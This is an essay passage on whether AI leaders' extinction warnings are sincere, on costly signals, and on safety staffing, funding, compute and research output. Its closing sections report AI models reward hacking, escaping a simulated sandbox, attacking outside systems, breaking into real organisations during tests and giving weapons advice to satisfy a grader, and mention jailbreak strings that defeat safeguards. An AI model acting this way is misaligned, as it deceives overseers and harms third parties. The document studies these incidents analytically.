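Frontier companies depend on a small number of researchers who could work for any of their competitors, and many of those researchers are worried about AI. A chief executive who dismissed the danger might lose them. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite such practices just to show they would fit in at Anthropic.

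The events of September 2026 fit this explanation well. On Sunday 6 September, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Two days later, Coxon announced his departure from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei published his essay that Saturday. Staff pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because Amodei had already asked for binding law in June. VandeHei and Allen report that by late November, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

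Resignations are often better evidence of sincerity than essays because the speaker gives up more. According to NDTV, Coxon left before his equity had vested. *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that an estimated 600 Anthropic employees each made more than $100 million from the flotation, so a researcher who left early could have given up a great deal. A critic of Anthropic notes in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) that a communications firm sought interviews for Coxon. That suggests someone wanted the resignation to get attention, but it doesn't show that Anthropic arranged it or that Coxon was insincere.

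Companies have also discouraged staff from speaking, which is hard to reconcile with a publicity campaign. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. After the news site Vox exposed the practice, Altman apologised and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements.

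thezvi claims that current employees still feel pressure not to discuss extinction, especially at Anthropic, and sometimes lack permission. He argues that a company using such fears for marketing or regulatory capture would not censor its own staff. The argument has some force, but a company could like the message and still want its chief executive to control it. Employees are also more likely than executives to name a particular model or a manager's decision, which could embarrass the company or expose it to a lawsuit.

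### Blame and China

After an accident, a company that had warned about AI could claim that it had been open about the danger and that legislators had failed to act. American companies that sell shares must also disclose serious risks to investors, who can sue if a company leaves them out, so a warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of what executives believe.

Public warnings can also increase a company's legal risk, because they help a victim show that the company knew about the danger. According to thezvi, a legal advocacy group has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A leader seeking protection from lawsuits would probably ask for it in any new law, but Amodei wants companies to remain liable even if they comply with it.

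Leaders may instead be trying to avoid stricter rules. EconoTimes suggests that a voluntary slowdown could put off the bill to ban superintelligence. This motive is plausible for the proposals of 30 November, which came after the Democrats won Congress. It is a weaker explanation for Amodei's request for regulation in June, three months before Casar and Sanders introduced the bill.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September essay as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. This is partly true, since Amodei openly gives competition with authoritarian states as a reason to support export controls and oppose a pause.

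But this aim does not explain the rest of his plan. His speed limit would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. A company that cared only about beating China would also have little reason to give up part of a short lead by delaying its next model. He could have supported export controls and opposed every limit at home.

### What would a costly signal look like?

Nobody outside can observe sincerity, but people can look for costly signals, which are statements or acts that an insincere party would not find worth the price. Let B be what a company gains if people believe it. Let Cₛ be what the signal costs a sincere company and Cᵢ what it costs an insincere one. The signal tells them apart only if:

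Cₛ < B < Cᵢ

If B is greater than both costs, sincere and insincere companies both send the signal, so observers can't use it to tell them apart. If B is smaller than both, neither sends it. The costs can differ because a sincere company values the safety it gains, which offsets part of what it spends.

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of what a delay could cost. The company takes in $17 billion a quarter, or about $7.8 billion in six weeks. It can still sell its existing models during a delay, so suppose a six-week delay costs it a tenth of that, about $800 million. If a sincere company values the extra safety at $500 million, its net cost is $300 million. The benefit figures below are invented.

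| Signal | Cost to a sincere company | Cost to an insincere company | Benefit if people believe it | Who sends it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An essay | $1 million | $1 million | $100 million | Both |
| Six-week delay, small benefit | $300 million | $800 million | $200 million | Neither |
| Six-week delay, medium benefit | $300 million | $800 million | $500 million | Only the sincere company |
| Six-week delay, large benefit | $300 million | $800 million | $1,500 million | Both |

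An essay takes so little effort that an insincere leader would also write one. A delay can distinguish sincere leaders from insincere ones, but only if the reward for it isn't too large. Anthropic's shares rose 10% on the day of the announcement, which is roughly $150 billion for a company worth about $1.5 trillion. If the announcement caused even a hundredth of that rise, shareholders gained $1.5 billion from it, and an insincere company would also have found the delay worthwhile.

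The cost of the delay is also uncertain. Chips that are not training a new model can serve paying customers, which would make the delay cheaper. One critic quoted by HotAir accuses Anthropic of missing its schedule and calling this restraint. If that were true, the delay would have cost nothing extra and would not be a signal.

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner distinguish four kinds of cost that can make a signal credible.

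| Kind of cost | When the company pays | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public promise | Amodei's statement to investors on the day of the listing |
| Sunk cost | At once, with no way to recover it | The weeks Anthropic loses by training its next model later |
| Instalment cost | Repeatedly, for as long as it keeps the commitment | Continuing access for embedded evaluators |
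| Reducible cost | At first, though it may earn the money back | Moving more than 100 staff to alignment and security, which La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports |

A public promise ties a company's hands only if others can tell when it has been broken and can penalize the company. Amodei's statement is too vague for others to tell, and Anthropic had already withdrawn its more precise pledge to pause. Moving staff costs Anthropic money, but customers also want secure models that follow instructions, so the company may earn much of it back. Evaluators are a stronger signal while they stay, because the company keeps bearing the expense and risks an unfavourable report from each evaluation.

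Imbrie and colleagues used Anthropic's delayed release of its first model as an example of a costly signal. The company had a version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but, to avoid speeding up the AI race, didn't release it until March 2023, after ChatGPT. It gave up the chance to be first when few people outside the field would have rewarded it for waiting, so the delay is better evidence of sincerity than most of what company leaders have done since. Toner, a co-author, was on OpenAI's board when the report appeared, and Altman complained to her that it criticised OpenAI. A few weeks later, she and other directors voted to remove him.

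### Mixed motives, and whether the warnings are true

The six explanations are compatible. Amodei can believe that AI is dangerous, expect careful practices to attract good researchers and notice that the rules he favours would suit his company. Alberto considers him "mostly honest" and doesn't think Anthropic's need to satisfy investors rules out other concerns. Companies also tend to hire and promote people whose beliefs suit the business, so a firm's warnings can serve its interests without anyone being cynical.

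Mixed motives probably influence the remedies leaders propose more than their warnings. Each leader is likely to prefer safety measures his own company can accept. Altman and Brockman proposed standards set by developers, while Amodei proposed a waiting period but no halt. This is a good reason to be more sceptical of the details of a company's proposal than of its description of the danger.

A speaker's motive does not determine whether a warning is true. A locksmith who profits from fear of burglars may still be right that burglaries are common. The same applies to critics of the warnings. Sacks invests in technology companies, and the Global Times speaks for a government with its own AI industry, but both could still be right.

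A speaker's motives matter more when people have only the speaker's word for something. The victim and outside investigators also described the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so people don't have to trust OpenAI to believe it happened. Outsiders can also check Anthropic's claim about encryption, and cryptographers have formed a group to review it. But Amodei bases his predictions of what AI systems could do in six to twelve months partly on unreleased models that few outsiders have seen, so his interests are a reason to want a second opinion.

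### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some researchers in AI ethics object that even sincere warnings of extinction do damage by drawing attention away from existing harms such as discrimination and false information. This would benefit companies, because discussing future machines is easier than answering for their current products. The objection is plausible because newspapers and legislators can only deal with so many issues at once.

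In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about the harm AI already does. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and the UK, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then asked how concerned they were about various risks.

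In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to come from who was in them.

The experiments are strong evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, because participants read a few headlines and answered soon afterwards. The study also predates the incidents of 2026, when many people began hearing much more about AI escaping control.

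A more important limit is that people can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias, whereas money and staff time spent on one can't be spent on the other. In 2025 the British government decided that its AI institute would not work on bias. This looks more like the displacement critics fear, although ministers could have dropped the subject for political reasons.

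Conference papers show no such displacement so far. In Silva's count, the share of papers on AI ethics kept growing between 2020 and 2025, though the share on safety grew much faster. The count cannot rule out that ethics would have grown faster without competition from safety.

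## Have money, staff and computing power followed the attention?

The number of people at AI safety organisations nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. Governments, charities and companies have spent or promised hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety work, a tiny amount compared with what companies spend on AI. Frontier AI companies probably have the largest safety budgets, but they disclose little about them.

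### Staff

AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. The 2025 figure comes from a public count of 70 technical organisations and 45 that work on policy, governance or advocacy. Technical staff roughly doubled, from 300 to 600, and non-technical staff grew from 100 to 500. The compiler found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites.

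The count is too low in some places and too high in others. It lists ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, though one researcher puts the number at about 18, and it leaves out many Chinese groups. Apart Research appears twice, with ten people in one entry and 40 in the other. The count also misses most academics who divide their time between safety and other work, so it is a better measure of the dedicated field than of everyone who does safety research.

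The number of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025. A doubling of technical staff at dedicated organisations could hardly have produced this fifteenfold increase.

The count is probably least reliable for the frontier companies, because an engineer who builds filters for a product may count as safety staff at one company and product staff at another. It lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees at the time, so 15 would be one in 200.

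A single company can also change these numbers quickly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in an effort that began in April 2026. That number equals about a quarter of the technical staff in the 2025 count. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

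Much of this was ordinary computer security, such as reducing the number of accounts that could reach customer data. But the engineers also restricted access to model weights, which helps prevent catastrophic misuse. In November Anthropic began moving more staff. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from work on the models' capabilities to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic made these moves while it delayed its next model, so they may be temporary too.

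### Money

Among governments, Britain has provided the most money. It started the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year. The US Congress allowed the institute's American counterpart up to $10 million in 2024. The European Commission planned to spend €46.5 million setting up its AI Office, which also promotes the use of AI in Europe.

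The charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited researchers in February 2025 to apply for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research. Companies' early contributions were smaller. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several donors in a safety research fund of just over $10 million.

Some later pledges are very large but vague. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", but did not say how it would divide the money. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would be worth about $120 billion at the listing price of $83 a share. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* describes these pledges as non-binding. The company also issued about 847 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the same price, to a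 public benefit subsidiary. Mint does not mention any of these shares being set aside for AI safety. If the founders gave 1% of their pledged shares to safety research, the gift would be worth about twice the total in the table below.

| Source | Amount for one year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture, embedded evaluation | $400 million | At least $1 billion each over five years |
| UK AI Security Institute | $88 million | Budget of £66 million |
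| EU AI Office | $50 million | Set-up money, counted as if spent in one year |
| Open Philanthropy | $40 million | One call for proposals in 2025 |
| US institute | $10 million | Maximum for 2024 |
| Total | $588 million | |

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times tally made after their first-quarter results. The ratio is:

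$588 million ÷ $725,000 million = 0.0008, or 0.08%

That is about $1 of safety spending for every $1,230 of capital spending. A rough check gives a similar result. If each of the 1,100 people in the staff count cost $300,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be $330 million, or about 0.05% of capital spending.

This ratio compares different kinds of spending. Capital spending buys buildings and chips that last for years, while most of the safety money pays for salaries and other running costs. The four companies' data centres also serve ordinary cloud customers, and some of the chips in them run safety research. The safety figures come from different years, include pledges not yet spent and leave out many smaller donors. Most importantly, they leave out almost all of companies' internal safety spending. The ratio therefore shows that the safety money outsiders can see is small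 by comparison, but it can't show what share of the AI industry's spending goes to safety.

### Computing power

Frontier companies do not appear to publish what share of their computing power goes to safety. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, without giving a number. Epoch AI, a research group, divides AI companies' spending into computing for research and development, other computing, staff, and everything else. None of these categories separates safety from other work.

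The missing number could be large. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. If 5% of that went to safety, safety spending would be almost $500 million in three months, not far below the table's total for a whole year.

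Epoch AI also estimates that spending on computing grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A safety team at Anthropic would need four times as much computing power each year to keep the same share. A company could therefore spend far more on safety than the year before while safety's share of its computing power fell.

OpenAI has come closest to giving a figure for the share of computing power that goes to safety. In August 2026 it said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to computing needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). At that rate, monitoring takes about a sixth of the total computing power used for monitored work (20 units out of 120). The added 20% happens to match the figure OpenAI promised its superalignment team in 2023, but monitoring only catches misbehaviour by the models a company already has.

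The AI Futures Project proposes that companies reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and for transparent safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines where the computing power should come from if safety research gets more. Taking it from customers worsens their service now, while taking it from capability research delays more capable models, which gives safety researchers more time but postpones the benefits. In Gan's economic model, it should come from customers if they stand to gain a lot from the finished technology, and from both customers and capability research if they would gain less.

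In the model's standard case, early safety research paid for by customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. Gan assumed the starting probabilities, so these results illustrate a trade-off and are not a forecast. A regulator could enforce a minimum share only if companies reported how they use their chips.

### What companies publish

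Published papers are another sign of what companies work on. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback in training, 19 about mechanistic interpretability and 10 about robustness. None was about controlling an AI system that might be working against its developers, or about risks from interactions between AI systems.

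Delaney and colleagues also considered where companies have a commercial reason to do safety research. Such research might improve their reputation, help them comply with regulation or make their products more useful. Training a model with human feedback, for example, also makes it answer customers better. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little new reason to study interactions between AI systems, designs that are safe from the start, or "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the fault.

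The forecast has been only partly right. By 2026 the three largest machine learning conferences had accepted 45 papers on safety among several AI systems, by authors of all kinds, but only five on model organisms. Anthropic has since published a large model-organism experiment after its models broke into other organisations, which suggests that an embarrassing incident can give a company a new reason to do such research.

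A larger study with a broader definition of safety, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), compared five companies with six American universities. It used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, including work on bias, among 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. With credit for each paper divided among institutions in proportion to their authors, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies published fewer than half as many generative AI papers as the universities but received about 50% more citations for them.

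Strauss and colleagues argue that companies mostly study models before release and neglect what happens afterwards. Only 4% of company papers covered areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of university papers. They found just four papers on content moderation and filtering, although companies use both widely. Companies hold the records that would show how their products cause harm, but those records could help people sue them.

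The 4% figure is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, so it is about a quarter the size of their output on safety and reliability. Strauss and colleagues found these papers by keyword. Their medical terms included "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could easily miss a paper on diagnosing patients. Even so, a better search would probably not close such a wide gap.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) has newer data, to the end of 2025. A language model classified 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title alone. Safety's share of these publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product teams began to publish more. These shares are also weak evidence about effort, because a blog post can represent a week's work or a year's.

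### Work that never becomes a paper

Companies can reply that papers show only a fraction of their safety work. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company may leave a method unpublished because attackers could learn to defeat it, competitors could copy it, or nobody wants to write the paper. Much of the work is also part of product development. Anthropic, for example, froze changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring of 2026 to fix faults in them. That took a lot of staff time but wouldn't show up in a count of papers.

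The reply is largely right, but it makes the claim harder to check. A company may do more than it publishes, but outsiders have to take its word for it unless an evaluator can inspect its internal work. Internal work can also fall short. Axios reports that the Future of Life Institute, in its index, credited companies for monitoring their models' written reasoning and for interpretability research, but judged these measures inadequate to stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control.

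Some former insiders are also critical. David Robinson worked at OpenAI for more than three years and led its work on safety transparency. After leaving in 2026, he wrote that the company tends to fix problems only once they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He thought AI companies should learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where engineers build in several independent protections. If he is right, a company could spend heavily on safety but spend much of that money only after problems have emerged.

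### What caused the jump in safety papers?

The share of safety papers at the leading conferences nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The pause letter and the extinction statement, both published in the spring of 2023, may have caused the rise, but so may the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier, newly announced grants, or Meta's release of language models whose weights academics could study. We would expect to see different evidence depending on which explanation is right.

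| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of 2023 | A jump at conferences with deadlines after May 2023, and more papers on catastrophe | Safety's share at each conference by submission deadline; authors' stated reasons |
| ChatGPT | A rise in all research on language models, with safety a steady share of it | Safety papers as a share of language-model papers each year |
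| New funding | Growth mainly among authors who received the new grants | Acknowledgments before and after the grants |
| Open models | Growth mainly in studies that need a model's weights, especially at universities | Which models each paper tested |

If the statements mattered most, safety's share of papers should have risen sharply between NeurIPS 2023 and ICLR 2024, the next conference with a large deadline. NeurIPS papers were due in mid-May 2023, about seven weeks after the pause letter and two weeks before the extinction statement, and ICLR papers were due in late September. A sharp rise would not prove that the statements caused it, however, because Meta released Llama 2, a widely used open model, in July.

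There is fairly strong evidence that funding was not the main cause of the growth in safety papers. Only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers at the three conferences have a verified tie to a known safety organisation or funder, and papers without one account for most of the growth. Some of the money also came too late, such as the $10 million in grants for work on superhuman AI that OpenAI announced in December 2023. Few recipients could have finished a study in time for the 2024 conferences. But the search for ties misses some funders, and an early grant can produce a method that hundreds of unfunded researchers later use.

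ChatGPT and its competitors probably explain much more of the growth. Research on attacking, constraining and testing models grew faster than research on other safety subjects, and language models gave researchers something new to attack. Open models made some of this work much easier. In July 2023, for example, a team led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used open models to calculate strings of text that defeat safeguards, then found that many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT. Open models can't explain all of the growth, because anyone who pays for access can test a closed model's answers.

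Language models also do not fully explain why safety grew so much faster than AI ethics, since chatbots raise ethical problems such as discrimination as well as safety problems. Part of the difference comes from how Silva separated the two categories. The rest may be due to the 2023 warnings about extinction, which made the subject respectable and could have encouraged researchers to describe their work as safety.

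The warnings were probably not the main influence on what people studied, because scheming, biological risk and similar subjects still make up only a few per cent of safety papers. Technical safety organisations had also already been growing quickly since about 2020. Policy and advocacy organisations seem to have grown faster from around 2023, so the statements may have influenced them more than they influenced laboratory research.

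These causes are hard to separate because they also influenced one another. GPT-4 prompted the pause letter, and public concern gave funders a reason to spend more. On the evidence so far, the arrival of capable language models looks like the largest cause, with open models and public statements contributing. It would help to survey researchers who wrote safety papers in 2024 about why they chose their subject, although people do not always know or report their real reasons.

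### When safety research changed a model, and when it didn't

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because its researchers saw signs of reward hacking, one of the problems in the 2016 research agenda that Amodei co-wrote. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It also piled up disclaimers, exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a version from before these habits appeared and changed the training environments that had produced them.

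Anthropic had been developing tools to detect such behaviour since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reward hacking it noticed only late in training. In the spring it used these tools on a much larger scale. During the month-long freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. They put those environments back into training only after fixing them.

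An experiment suggests that this work mattered. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible, then tested it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. It would also give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models misbehaved as much.

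This comparison is better evidence than a company's general claim to take safety seriously, because the flawed training was the main difference between the two versions of the model. But it is limited because another language model simulated the results of every action, and 80 flawed environments are far more than a few that slip through ordinary checks. The account also comes from Anthropic, which benefits if readers believe its precautions worked.

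Safety tests have also influenced a release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back to meet its safety standards, which the company sets itself. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public.

Research had much less effect on the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. The company blames them partly on its models, which explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in the documents it published with earlier models, but its models still broke into three organisations during tests. Anthropic acknowledges that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that someone had mistakenly left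 internet access open.

Anthropic's checks on training failed in a similar way. Automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the company kept training its models in those environments for longer than it should have.
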